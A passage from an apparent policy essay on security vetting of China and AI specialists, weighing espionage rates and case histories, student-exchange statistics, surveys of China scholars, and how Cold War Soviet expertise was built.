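If *f* is 10 percent, connections multiply the odds of spying by about 12. At 30 percent, they multiply them by about three, and at 58 percent, they are no use to a vetter. Any of these values might be true of some agency, since a bureau full of diplomats and linguists surely has a higher *f* than a missile base.

Even the first number is not quite the right one, because 29 of the 67 recent spies had no clearance when they began. Some were immigrants whom a foreign government had recruited to watch other immigrants or collect public information, and they almost by definition had foreign ties. Herbig does not give the share with foreign ties among the 37 who held clearances. Investigators also look far more closely into a spy's life than into a colleague's, so they are more likely to find the spy's foreign relatives.

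Herbig and Wiskoff acknowledged the same gap when they looked at misconduct. Four-fifths of the spies they studied had shown at least one of the conditions or behaviours that the clearance rules treat as a concern, such as debt or drug use. But Herbig and Wiskoff could not say how far this differed from the rate among cleared people who never spied.

The rate of spying among cleared people in general can be estimated roughly. The 37 cleared spies began spying over 26 years, or about 1.4 a year. The Pentagon alone had 2.1 million clearances in 2000, so the rate is below one known new spy per million cleared people a year, or at most about two in 100,000 over a thirty-year career. Undetected spies would raise the figure, perhaps by several times.

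### An invented example

Suppose 10,000 people with deep ties to China apply for clearances, and five of them would spy if cleared. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented. Five in 10,000 is about 25 times the highest rate just estimated for cleared people in general, so the example favors the security side.

A strict screen rejects four-fifths of the future spies and one-fifth of the loyal applicants. It stops four spies and turns away 1,999 loyal people, about 500 for each spy stopped. A looser screen rejects half of the future spies and one-twentieth of the loyal applicants. It stops 2.5 spies on average and turns away about 500 loyal people, or 200 for each spy stopped.

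The government is choosing whether to move from the loose screen to the strict one, so the difference between the two matters more than their averages. The strict screen stops 1.5 more spies and rejects about 1,500 more loyal people, which is about 1,000 loyal experts rejected for each extra spy stopped.

Whether that is too many depends, as in the earlier formula, on the harm of a betrayal and the value of an expert's work. Suppose each rejected expert would have been worth $200,000 more to the government, over a whole career, than the person who got the job instead. The strict screen pays for itself only if the spies it keeps out would have done more than $200 million of damage each, on average. Walker and Conrad probably did far more damage than that, but many others did far less, and 19 of Herbig's 67 recent spies passed no information. An expert who prevented a serious misreading of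 China might be worth much more than $200,000.

The answer depends heavily on the rate of spying. If 50 of the 10,000 would spy, the strict screen turns away about 100 experts for each extra spy it stops, and looks much better. If only one would, it turns away about 5,000. The missing comparison therefore matters a great deal. Officials who favour strict rules and scholars who oppose them may be assuming different rates, and nobody outside government can show which is closer to the truth. People inside government may not know either, because rejected applicants never get the chance to betray anything.

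An analyst of Chinese AI companies does not need to see war plans or the names of agents. Withholding them also reduces the damage she could do as a spy, so it makes sense to reject fewer loyal people to keep a spy out of the job.

### When people decide to spy

Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few people seek access to secrets intending to spy. Most decide later, under pressure of money, resentment or a personal crisis. About a quarter of the 150 spies they studied had recently had a life change such as a divorce, a death or a new love affair. This is another problem for the invented screens, which depend on future spies showing some sign when they apply. Herbig and Wiskoff recommended spending less on first-time applicants and more on people who already hold clearances, which is roughly what continuous vetting now tries to do.

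Later checks had a poor record at the time. At least six people kept or gained clearances while spying. Conrad's Top Secret clearance was renewed in 1978, three years after he started spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to the Soviets and East Germans, despite a lavish lifestyle that he explained with conflicting stories. Databases that flag sudden wealth might be more likely to catch someone like Hall.

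Initial vetting for foreign ties would have worked less well in the case of Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer who worked as a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii. In 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference and began an affair with her. He later told her about nuclear war plans and missile defences. He was required to report the relationship, and did so on a form that altered her name to look like a man's. Bishop went to prison for more than seven years. He was not an area expert, and the affair began after he was first vetted.

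### Spies who knew their subject

Some spies did have the knowledge that governments want from area experts. The most important Chinese case is Larry Wu-tai Chin, a CIA translator. Born in China, he had worked for American officials there in the 1940s, and in 1952 he joined the CIA service that monitored foreign broadcasts. He passed secrets to Beijing for about three decades, continuing after he retired. The FBI arrested him in 1985. A jury convicted him in February 1986, and he killed himself in jail before he was sentenced. Herbig and Wiskoff list him among the most successful American spies and as one of four who may have made $1 million or more.

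The CIA employed Chin for his fluent Chinese, which gave him access to the documents Beijing wanted. His case supports the security side more strongly than any average does. But it dates from a time when checks on foreign ties were looser, so it is better evidence for the need for some screening than for how strict screening should be now.

Glenn Shriver's case is closer to the situation of a young AI analyst with a master's degree from Beijing. Shriver, from Michigan, studied in Shanghai as an undergraduate and returned after graduating. He answered an advertisement offering money for essays on politics, and the people who paid him turned out to be Chinese intelligence officers. They encouraged him to find a government job and paid him about $70,000 as he twice failed the State Department's entrance exam and then applied to the CIA. On his CIA application, he denied any contact with a foreign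 government. He was arrested in 2010, before he had gained access to anything, and was sentenced to four years in prison.

The Shriver case shows that study in China carries some risk. Chinese intelligence officers looked for recruits like him among foreign students in Shanghai because some of those students later work for their governments. But vetting stopped him without any rule against studying in China. He was condemned for secretly taking money and lying, and an honest applicant with the same degree would have had no such conduct to hide.

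Three people who spied for Cuba are harder for the vetting system to handle. Marta Rita Velazquez was a graduate student at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, a training ground for American diplomats, when Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1983. She then recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. The two travelled to Cuba on false passports for training, then went into government. Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for about 17 years.

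Walter Kendall Myers taught at the same school. Cuban officers told him to look for a job with access to secrets, and he became an analyst of Europe at the State Department. He and his wife Gwendolyn spied for three decades without pay. Myers told the judge that they had wanted to help the Cuban people defend their revolution.

These people are exceptions to the finding that few seek access in order to spy, and it is uncomfortable that two of them came from area studies before becoming analysts. A spy like Montes does damage that a code clerk cannot, because she not only handed over secrets but also helped write her own government's assessments of the country she was spying for. Rules about relatives and declared travel were little use against her or Myers, because political conviction tied them to Cuba and they made their important journeys in secret.

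### Two cases against China and Asia specialists

Recent prosecutions show why an arrest should not count as a betrayal. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Ashley Tellis with unlawfully keeping national defence information. Tellis, an Indian-born scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and one of Washington's best-known experts on South Asia, also advised the State Department and worked as a Pentagon contractor. The FBI said that agents had found more than a thousand pages marked Secret or Top Secret at his home in Virginia, and that he had met Chinese officials several times over the previous few years.

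Prosecutors did not charge him with giving the officials anything, and his lawyers said they would contest the allegations, especially any suggestion that he had worked for a foreign adversary. If proven, the charge would show only that a scholar mishandled documents. The meetings prove little on their own, since foreign policy experts routinely talk to Chinese diplomats. Still, counterintelligence officers could reasonably worry about someone who keeps secret papers at home and dines with Chinese officials.

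In the British case, prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, who had worked in Parliament as a researcher on China, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, in April 2024 under the Official Secrets Act 1911. Both men had lived in China. They denied the charge, which was passing information useful to an enemy. Prosecutors dropped the case in September 2025, weeks before the trial was due to start. They said they had been unable to get the evidence they needed from the government that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences.

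The 1911 law required prosecutors to show that China counted as an "enemy", and Parliament had already replaced it for later conduct with the National Security Act 2023. The collapse therefore reflects that law more than what the two men did. No jury heard the evidence, and they are presumed innocent. But they had spent well over a year as accused spies, and anyone in Westminster considering a career in Chinese affairs could see that.

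### Offers of consulting work

Foreign intelligence services can approach people who already have a clearance instead of waiting for an expert to apply for one. They often do so by offering consulting work.

Herbig describes how this worked in the case of Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwanese-born furniture importer in Louisiana with a handler in China. In the late 1990s Kuo met James Fondren at their country club. Fondren was a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who was trying to start a consulting business. Kuo offered to pay him for opinion papers on Asian affairs, saying they were for a friend in Hong Kong. Fondren got $800 to $1,500 a paper, and Kuo was the only client his business ever had. In 2001 Fondren returned to government, at Pacific Command's liaison office in Washington, and regained his Top Secret clearance. He kept writing, and by 2008 he had produced 30 papers, some of which drew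 on classified reports.

Kuo also recruited Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped for a well-paid consulting job after retirement. Kuo said he was setting up a defence firm in Taiwan and promised Bergersen a part in it. Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan, a friendly government, but it went to China. A hidden camera recorded Kuo tucking a fold of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen got nearly five years in prison and Fondren three. Kuo's sentence of more than fifteen years was later cut to five because he helped convict Fondren.

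Fondren and Bergersen each wanted a second career, and Kuo made them feel they had one. Neither was working for money from a Chinese relative, so a stricter rule about relatives would not have stopped them. A rule requiring officials to account for outside income might have caught Fondren.

The internet has since made the approach much easier. Jun Wei Yeo, a doctoral student from Singapore, pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China. He had followed his handlers' advice to set up a fake consulting company and advertise jobs online. More than 400 people sent him CVs, about nine in ten of them American military or government personnel with security clearances.

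## Student numbers, recruitment and surveys of China scholars

Clearance decisions and espionage records both leave out people who never applied for a clearance. If a student turns down a year in Beijing because she may want a government job, neither source records her choice, but it lowers the number of Americans studying in China. Students also stay away for other reasons, so that number is hard to interpret.

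*America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), from the US-China Education Trust, a Washington non-profit that promotes educational exchange, is the fullest recent attempt to interpret them. The Trust's working group, led by the China scholar David Lampton, consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals between September 2025 and January 2026, including American universities, the FBI and ODNI. In December most of the group went to Beijing to meet Chinese scholars and officials. The group reported that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, mostly on short undergraduate programmes, compared with 11,000 in 2019. It expects a critical shortage of people with firsthand knowledge of China within a decade, as today's specialists retire.

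The group did not survey students, so its only evidence on why they stay away is what officials, university staff and scholars told it. Its members also had reasons to want more Americans in China. A grant from the US Embassy in Beijing paid for the work, and several members had built their careers on studying the country. But some had also seen the value of China expertise while working in government. Mark Lambert was the State Department's China coordinator until January 2025, and Dennis Wilder had been a senior CIA official for East Asia. Wilder studied Mandarin in Hong Kong, which is slight evidence against the group's view that study elsewhere cannot replace time on the mainland.

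### The yearly counts

The group's figures come from Open Doors, a yearly survey of American universities by the Institute of International Education (IIE). Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026) has these counts of Americans who studied in China for academic credit.

| Academic year | Americans in China |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 |
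| 2020/21 | 382 |
| 2021/22 | 211 |
| 2022/23 | 469 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 |

The count peaked at nearly 15,000 in 2011/12, according to The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026).

The figure "fewer than 2,000" comes from the last row, which covers a year that ended in the summer of 2024, although *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026) gives it as the number for 2026. It includes only study for credit, usually towards an American degree, so the applicant in the first section, who took a whole master's degree in Beijing, would probably not be counted.

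The former diplomat Beatrice Camp recounts in *Where Will the Next Generation of China Hands Come From?* that before Ambassador Nicholas Burns left Beijing in January 2025, he asked his staff to contact Chinese universities, and they found 1,104 American students. That number is compatible with the Open Doors figure if the embassy counted students enrolled at one time and Open Doors counted everyone who studied in China during a year.

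IIE published its next edition on November 16, 2026. According to IIE's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026), 313,824 Americans studied abroad for credit in 2024/25, 5 percent more than the year before. Nine of the 25 most popular destinations, including Taiwan, Japan and South Korea but not China, had their highest numbers ever. The 5 percent increase implies that about 299,000 Americans studied abroad in 2023/24, so only about one in 170 went to China that year.

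Chinese officials use much larger numbers. During a visit to Washington in autumn 2026, Xi Jinping invited 100,000 young Americans to China over five years, double the target he set in 2023, which state media reported had been met ahead of schedule. *Should young Americans study in China?* (Ng, 2026) describes the invitation and the American debate about it. Most of the visits to China last one to three weeks. The Trust welcomes them but doubts that they will add to the supply of experts soon.

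A small number of students can produce good experts if they stay long enough. According to *Fewer US students are studying in China*, about 3,500 Americans, or roughly 700 a year, went to China for academic purposes between 1979 and 1983, and some of them are now senior specialists. A count of Americans who now spend a year or more there would be more useful, but the Trust's report does not give one. It does describe the fall among postgraduates as even steeper.

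### Which causes the numbers can separate

The count fell by more than 3,000 between 2011/12 and 2018/19, about a quarter of the whole decline since the peak. The pandemic cannot explain that part, which came before it. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, blames American trade restrictions after Donald Trump took office in 2017, but the table shows no fall between 2017/18 and 2018/19. Lampton points to the barriers that American scholars met in archives and fieldwork after Xi came to power in 2012. The timing of those barriers fits the decline better, but they probably mattered less to undergraduates, few of whom need archives.

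The pandemic caused the collapse to 211, but it doesn't explain why China then recovered so much less than its neighbours. Nor does a general loss of interest in East Asia, given the records in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Something about mainland China in particular was keeping Americans away. But some of the shortfall may have been delay, because China reopened its borders only in early 2023 and universities plan exchanges a year or more ahead. The count nearly quadrupled in the first full academic year after the reopening.

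Washington closed its own programmes at the same time. Trump ended the Fulbright exchanges with China and Hong Kong in 2020, and the Peace Corps programme and several fellowships also ended. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow’s China Experts* (2026), Rosie Levine, the Trust's executive director, and Rush Doshi list Fulbright, the Boren awards and the Critical Language Scholarship as still suspended in September 2026. Because the closures and the pandemic began in the same year, their effects on student numbers cannot be separated using yearly totals. The closures probably reduced the supply of experts more than the number of students, since these programmes supported serious language study and research. Students could take Chinese government money instead, but many are reluctant to, and anyone hoping for a clearance has an obvious reason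 to refuse it.

American universities have also cut back. After the pandemic, many either never reopened their China programmes or moved them to Taiwan. Rules meant to protect research in science and engineering now also slow down historians. In response to laws in some states, public universities have cancelled study trips and stopped ordering Chinese books and datasets. ChinaFile's *New Security Measures Curtailing the Study of China Alarm Educators* (2024) describes how a Florida law on partnerships with "countries of concern" left universities there unsure whether they could make offers to Chinese graduate students. Some of this pressure came too late to affect the 1,749. A House of Representatives committee published its attack on joint programmes, *CCP on the Quad*, in September 2024, and Georgia Tech moved to end its Chinese partnerships within a month.

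Individual scholars' caution is harder to measure. One scholar, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision*, tried to recruit five younger colleagues for an all-expenses-paid health conference in China. Two never answered, and the other three were keen but declined within days. They may have been worried about university rules, American investigators, Chinese police or the flight, which now takes up to 24 hours.

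China's visa refusals and closed archives mainly affect doctoral students and professors, who are a small part of the Open Doors count. These obstacles could therefore greatly harm the training of experts without changing the totals much.

The 85 percent fall in student numbers is also poor evidence that vetting frightens students, and a full recovery would be poor evidence that it doesn't. Suppose, with invented proportions, that one in ten of the 11,639 students in 2018/19 wanted a job that required a clearance, and that fear of vetting later kept half of those away. That would be about 580 people, or 6 percent of the fall since then. Their absence would not be noticeable in the totals, but the government would have lost half of the likely recruits in that group.

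Comparing countries would help more. German and Australian students face the same Chinese visa officers as Americans but are not affected by American clearance rules or Fulbright closures. If their numbers had recovered and American numbers had not, the American causes would look more important. The Trust's group met Australian, British and New Zealand diplomats in Beijing but did not publish such a comparison.

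### The fear of failing vetting

The Trust found a "widespread perception" among students and scholars that time in China would keep them from holding a security clearance. Amy Gadsden, who runs China programmes at the University of Pennsylvania, says students ask her university about it all the time. By November 2026 the FBI was responding to the worry, according to The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students' careers?* (2026).

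Levine, who has a master's degree from Peking University's Yenching Academy, told The PIE News that there is no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances. Students avoid it anyway, she said, out of "an abundance of caution". The published Pentagon decisions support her view, since no judge refused a clearance because of study in China. That is limited reassurance for a student who hopes to join the CIA, which publishes no decisions. Levine's organisation also wants more students to go to China.

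Besides refusal, students may reasonably fear an FBI interview, even if they have nothing to hide. In the two years to September 2019, FBI agents questioned at least five Americans who had studied at the Yenching Academy, to find out whether Chinese intelligence had co-opted them, according to ChinaFile's *Why Is the FBI Investigating Americans Who Study in China?* (2019). The agents had reason to ask, since Chinese officers had recruited Glenn Shriver after his studies in Shanghai. The Trust itself wants universities to warn students leaving for China that Chinese intelligence has approached Americans there.

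Agencies told the Trust that the prospect of a longer wait also puts off some good candidates who have studied in China. The report has no figures for that wait. The semiconductor professor and the mechanical engineer each waited between eighteen months and three years for a decision, but their cases were contested, and most applicants wait much less.

Vetting is hardly a factor for some students. Josh Lipman, a public policy student in Washington whom Ng interviewed, could not remember which China programmes his university offered. He thought firsthand experience of China might even help a career.

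### What China scholars report about access and pressure

People who do go to China may learn less than those who argue for expertise assume, or may learn it on terms set by the Chinese government. Critics often say that scholars who depend on visas avoid subjects and conclusions the government dislikes. If so, the experts whom vetting keeps out would be less valuable than they seem.

Greitens and Truex (2019) provided the first systematic figures in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*. In May 2018 they emailed 1,967 social scientists and historians who study China and work in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Hong Kong. They received 562 complete responses, a rate of 28.6 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents worked in the United States and 7 percent in Britain. The questions about repression covered the previous ten years.

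| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| An archive refused entry or documents (archive users only) | 26% |
| Interviewees withdrew without explanation (scholars using interviews or observation) | 17% |
| Someone contacted a Chinese colleague or friend about the scholar's work | 12% |
| Authorities interviewed the scholar | 9% |
| Authorities pressed the scholar to cooperate | 5.7% |
| The scholar had difficulty getting a visa (excluding Chinese citizens) | 5% |
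| Authorities briefly detained or physically intimidated the scholar | 2.5% |
| The scholar believed China had banned him or her | 2.1% |

Greitens and Truex call such experiences "rare but real". Historians had the most trouble getting documents, and 41 percent of those who used archives had been refused access. Archivists seldom gave political reasons and usually said staff were digitising the files.

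Many of the scholars surveyed had adapted. About 49 percent had at some point described a project differently while in China, 24 percent had shifted a project towards something less sensitive, and 16 percent had dropped one altogether. Graduate students were more likely than full professors to have changed a project's focus (38 percent against 20 percent). Sixty-eight percent thought self-censorship was a concern for the field.

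The respondents objected to the idea that they were cowards or careerists. Many said they kept quiet to protect the Chinese people who had talked to them. They thought it was wrong to soften their scholarship, but that criticising China in public on matters outside their research was optional. They believed the habits of their disciplines and institutions influenced their work more than Beijing did.

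The surveys rely on self-reports, and a scholar who had changed a conclusion to please Beijing would be unlikely to admit it. But the behaviour scholars did admit to mostly concerns which subjects they study. An official could read only honest papers on China and still get a distorted picture, because some subjects would be missing. Research on facial recognition in Xinjiang, for example, would probably be among the first projects dropped. The charge that access to China compromises experts is therefore partly right about the field as a whole, but it is a much weaker reason to distrust a particular expert's account of what she did study. A government analyst who never needs another visa has less reason to hold back than a professor does.

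Chinese authorities pressed 5.7 percent of respondents, about 32 people, to cooperate, a finding that bears more directly on vetting. Security staff held one respondent in a hotel for three days and threatened to stop the scholar from leaving the mainland. The scholar pretended to agree, then told the university and the police after getting out. The foreign influence guideline covers this kind of pressure, and vetters hope people will report it as this scholar did. The figure is not a recruitment rate, because "cooperate" could mean anything from answering questions about a colleague to working as an informant. People who agreed to inform are also the least likely to have answered the survey.

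In this survey too, fear was more common than experience of repression. Two-thirds of the respondents considered their research sensitive, while 57 percent had experienced no repression. *Teaching Chinese Politics in the New Cold War*, a later survey of 144 teachers of Chinese politics, found a wider gap. Fifty of them worried that their course content might prevent them from getting a visa, but only two had actually had difficulty getting one. Greitens and Truex think that vagueness about what is forbidden serves Beijing, because people who don't know where the limits are keep well away from them. American clearance rules may unintentionally deter students in much the same way.

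In December 2018, after the survey closed, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. The pandemic then stopped most research in the country, and Truex concedes in *Researching China in Hard Times* that this made the survey out of date sooner. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites Truex's view that long fieldwork has become almost impossible, especially since 2020. The Trust is more hopeful, finding that useful research continues, that many Chinese departments still want American visitors, and that serious incidents are extremely rare.

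A newer survey, reported by Ito, Lim and colleagues (2025) in *Researching China from Japan*, covers China scholars in Japan. Chinese authorities had told 11.3 percent of respondents directly that their work was sensitive, and 27.1 percent had met some difficulty in their research. About 3 percent had faced physical threats or brief detention, and 21.8 percent had met censorship or had to get official approval before presenting or publishing in China. The figures for direct warnings and detention are close to those of 2018, when 9 percent reported a direct warning. Conditions may still have changed, because Greitens and Truex found that scholars who spent more time in China had more trouble there, so a scholar who stops going will report less of it.

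### Hiring people who know both China and AI

Levine told The PIE News that the government can't hire enough Americans with firsthand experience of China to staff the relevant offices. The Trust heard the same from agencies. Neither Levine nor the Trust says how many posts are vacant or in which offices.

The claim also fits awkwardly with another common explanation of the shortage. *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?* (Chen 2026) reports that a lack of career paths is driving people out of the field. Unfilled posts and a lack of career paths can exist together if the posts require a clearance that takes a long time to get, or if agencies want people with ten years' experience but few employers hire people who are still gaining it. In the second case, easier vetting would help little without more junior jobs.

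The evidence on AI is thinner still. The Trust studied only the social sciences and humanities. Its report is useful on the supply of people who might understand a Chinese regulator, but the Trust didn't count those who could also check a laboratory's claims about a model. Computer science students face tighter research-security rules than historians do, and the Trust's proposals would relax the rules mainly for historians.

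American universities teach many people who know Chinese and have technical skills, but most of them are from China. IIE counted 254,458 Chinese students in the United States in 2025/26. Of all international students, 57 percent studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If Chinese students chose these subjects at the same rate, about 145,000 of them did, though only some would work on anything close to AI. They generally can't hold a clearance unless they become American citizens. Those who do usually have parents in China, the tie that counted most heavily in the published decisions. So for this combination of skills, the rule about relatives may exclude more people than the fear of studying in Beijing does.

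Scientific collaboration can partly make up for a lack of specialists, because researchers who work with a Chinese laboratory learn what it is good at. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, argue that an exclusive focus on security has driven a steep decline in collaboration and is reducing what Americans can see of China's most advanced research. Their publisher, the Quincy Institute, favours a more restrained American foreign policy. In December 2024, the US and Chinese governments narrowed their science agreement to government-to-government research in the hard sciences, so it does not help university researchers who want to work with Chinese AI laboratories.

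### Two people for 27,000 research awards

The Pentagon checks the foreign ties of academics it pays to do publishable research, most of whom need no clearance. In May 2025, its inspector general judged that two staff were not enough to oversee the vetting of 27,000 awards for ties to China and other adversaries. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reported the finding after officials declassified it. If the two split the awards evenly and reviewed each once a year, they would have about nine minutes per award.

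Nine minutes is too little time for the judgement the rules require. Having written a paper with a scientist in China is not enough reason for an American professor to lose a grant. Officials have to consider the professor's outside funding and affiliations, and their dates. The Pentagon now plans to have software, including AI, do the screening. David Cattler, who ran DCSA until September 2025, told Sternstein that such tools are very good at finding patterns in large datasets but should support human analysts, who assess context and intent. Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, the Justice Department's programme against Chinese espionage, which led to several failed prosecutions of university researchers.

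With so few staff, hurried checks are more likely to miss a professor who is passing on secrets and to wrongly flag one who writes about AI safety with colleagues in Beijing. Adding staff would help only if they could read Chinese and knew the universities well enough to tell a civilian computing institute from one that works for the Chinese army. Agencies say such people are hard to hire.

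## How Soviet expertise was built during the Cold War

American agencies were short of experts on their main rival in the 1940s too. In 1946 the US government employed about two dozen specialists on the Soviet Union. Two years later the new CIA had 38 Soviet analysts, and only 12 of them spoke any Russian. These figures come from the historian David Engerman's article "The Cold War's Organization Man" (*Humanities*, 2009). His book *Know Your Enemy* covers the rise and fall of Sovietology, the study of the Soviet Union by Western universities, research institutes and governments.

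The founders of Sovietology learned a great deal about a country that few of them could visit, which suggests that area expertise doesn't always come from residence and friendships abroad. Only one American scholar, Robert Tucker, was in the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and he spent seven years waiting for Moscow to give his Russian wife an exit visa.

### Universities, foundations and the 1958 Act

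Soviet studies barely existed before the Second World War. In ChinaTalk's interview *Lessons from Cold War Sovietology + DC Meetup*, Engerman recalled that Samuel Harper, one of the field's main figures in the 1920s, said it consisted of "freaks and nuts" and counted himself among them. During the war, the Army and Navy ran Russian courses on American campuses. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner, hired scholars to study questions such as how much American aid the Soviet economy could absorb. These scholars left with friends in government and a high opinion of their work there.

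Columbia University opened its Russian Institute in 1946, with Rockefeller Foundation money and a core of wartime intelligence veterans. By 1953 it had trained nearly 170 students, about two dozen a year, for careers in government, journalism and universities, according to the Wilson Center's *The Origins of Russian Research Centers in America in the 1940s*. Harvard's Russian Research Center followed in February 1948. The Carnegie Corporation, another foundation, gave $75,000 to start it and promised ten times as much if the experiment worked.

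Harvard had professors who knew about Russia, but it did not choose them to run its centre. The director, Clyde Kluckhohn, was an anthropologist who had studied Japanese morale during the war, and none of the four scholars on the founding committee knew anything about Russia, as Engerman (2011) points out in *The Rise and Fall of Wartime Social Science*. Carnegie and Kluckhohn's colleagues thought general social scientists would understand Soviet society better than traditional Russia experts.

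Much of the early work was dull but necessary. A Joint Committee on Slavic Studies, chaired by Philip Mosely of Columbia, decided which libraries should hold which Soviet journals and tried to stop American postal inspectors from holding up copies of *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In 1956 it sent a young historian to arrange book purchases from Soviet publishers. It also organised a translation service, the *Current Digest of the Soviet Press*, which always lost money and relied on CIA subsidies that were officially secret.

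After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958. The Act paid for graduate fellowships in languages and area studies. It also gave universities matching funds for area studies centres, which let Berkeley, Wisconsin, Indiana and Michigan build programmes to rival Harvard's and Columbia's. University enrolments in foreign languages doubled between 1958 and 1962, with Spanish enrolments growing as fast as Russian.

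Officials did not always get the experts they wanted. Only one in six Americans on the later exchange programmes with the Soviet Union was a social scientist, Engerman writes in *Knowing the Enemy*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. The rest were mostly historians and students of literature. The Soviet Ministry of Higher Education decided who could come and which sources they could see, so it had more influence than Washington over what the Americans studied. China's control of visas and archives has a similar effect today.

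### The Refugee Interview Project

The Harvard centre's largest project, which ended in 1954, got round the lack of access to the Soviet Union by going to Germany, where some 50,000 displaced Soviet citizens were living in the American occupation zone. Army intelligence had finished with most of them. The Air Force first hired the University of Michigan to survey the displaced citizens. Among other things, it wanted a list of thirty Soviet cities to bomb or to spare. When the Michigan scholars could not turn their findings into advice of that kind, the Air Force gave Harvard a contract worth about $1 million, or almost $9 million in 2009 money.

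Two men inside the Air Force did a lot to bring about the contract. Raymond Sleeper, a lieutenant colonel, had earned a master's degree at Harvard under Kluckhohn. Raymond Bowers, a sociologist, ran the Human Relations Research Institute, the Air Force body that sponsored the project. Both believed that social science could help win the Cold War.

Secrecy caused the first difficulty. Harvard banned classified research, and the younger scholars needed to publish to have careers. When the centre was founded, the Harvard Crimson's *Kluckhohn to Quit Lectures For Research* had reported that the centre would make all its findings public. Kluckhohn therefore made unclassified reports a condition of any contract. But the Air Force wanted information it could use in operations, so he agreed to a separate contract under which he would pass relevant parts of the research into classified channels. One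 participant joked about how many difficulties this compromise had.

The team then needed clearances, because nobody could enter the refugee camps without one. Kluckhohn and his deputy, the sociologist Alex Inkeles, already had clearances from work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the government had never vetted most of the young Russian speakers who would do the interviewing. The Air Force could grant temporary clearances just before the team left for Germany if each member had filled in the questionnaire for a permanent one. The interviewers would be home before the investigations for their permanent clearances were finished.

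This made sense for interviewers who collected information from refugees. They would see few secrets, so a disloyal interviewer could have done little harm, and the project would have lost its fieldwork if it had waited for full vetting. The approach would be a poor precedent for an analyst who reads intelligence reports all day.

The interviewers asked everyone the same questions about work, family, schooling and the Party. They had special questionnaires for people with inside knowledge of factories, hospitals, the army or Party offices, and staff psychologists held sixty longer "depth interviews". Kluckhohn warned the Air Force not to treat the refugees as typical Soviet citizens. Many came from the western regions that the German army had overrun, and many had deserted or escaped, so critics of Stalin were overrepresented.

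Even so, the project concluded that the Soviet Union was a fairly stable industrial society, whose citizens were proud of its industry and liked its welfare system, and that American invaders could not expect a welcome. That conclusion is more persuasive because the sample was biased against Stalin. But the method was biased in the other direction, because Harvard's sociologists tended to assume that any existing institution must be helping to hold society together. Engerman thinks the results underplayed political repression and were a poor guide to Soviet politics.

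The Air Force's intelligence staff had little interest in any of this and sent Harvard a fourteen-page list of questions, almost all of them military. Inkeles and his colleague Raymond Bauer told their team that they were rebutting the idea that some friend of the Air Force had "bought a piece of Harvard University" and was sending it over for the staff's use.

In 1953 a senior officer tried to explain a "working model of the Soviet social system" to a House subcommittee. Representative Errett Scrivner of Kansas apparently pictured something like a model train, and he called for an end to all Air Force work in the social sciences. Senator Homer Ferguson could not believe that the Air Force had paid for a study of Soviet society instead of targets, and another senator called the programme insane. Kluckhohn appealed to President Eisenhower's national security adviser, who thought the complaints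 absurd, and the project survived. After the summer's controversy, however, the Air Force dissolved Bowers's institute, which had sponsored the project, and fired him.

The universities gained more from the project than the government did. Harvard's team produced a dozen or so specialised books and two widely read summaries, several of the young interviewers became leading professors, and historians still use the interview records. Once the institute was gone, the Air Force had little use for the reports. Vetting caused the project some trouble at the start, but most of the loss came from officials buying research they did not want.

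### Émigrés and suspect scholars

Russian émigrés knew the language and the country better than any wartime course could teach, but the early university programmes avoided hiring them, and universities mostly wanted them to teach the language. Engerman told ChinaTalk a story he had heard from Nicholas Riasanovsky, a distinguished historian whom Berkeley hired in 1955. When Riasanovsky arrived, the head of department told him, "I voted against your appointment", and explained that he didn't think Russians could be objective about their own history.

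The exclusion was far from complete. Michael Karpovich, the centre of a circle of exiled scholars, had taught at Harvard since 1927. Richard Pipes and Zbigniew Brzezinski, both born in Poland, rose quickly. Mosely also used Ford Foundation money to set up a Research Program on the USSR, which paid émigré scholars and former Soviet officials to write about what they had seen, though this made them sources for other people's work more than colleagues.

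Nobody suspected Riasanovsky of spying. The department head's objection, like Guideline B's concern with relatives, was based on a person's background rather than their conduct. It had some basis, since people who had fled Stalin had good reason to hate his government, and Pipes and Brzezinski were both firmly anti-Soviet. It is hard to judge how much the exclusion hurt the field. Engerman told Inside Higher Ed that one of the field's two main failings was its neglect of the Soviet Union's non-Russian peoples. Karpovich supervised eight dissertations about them, but only Pipes's was published. Engerman blames the difficulty of the languages, the lack of access, the belief that only Moscow mattered, and a theory that ethnic identity fades as societies modernise. He does not mention the treatment of émigrés, but exiles from Ukraine or the Caucasus would at least have known the languages.

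Even the best-connected scholars faced loyalty investigations. Mosely had lived in Moscow from 1930 to 1932, had married a Russian woman, and in the 1930s had praised the Soviet Union as a "defender of peace". By 1954 he held top secret clearances at nine agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Council. That January he learned that the government had revoked them, mainly because he had once belonged to the Institute of Pacific Relations, an Asia research organization that had included a few Communists.

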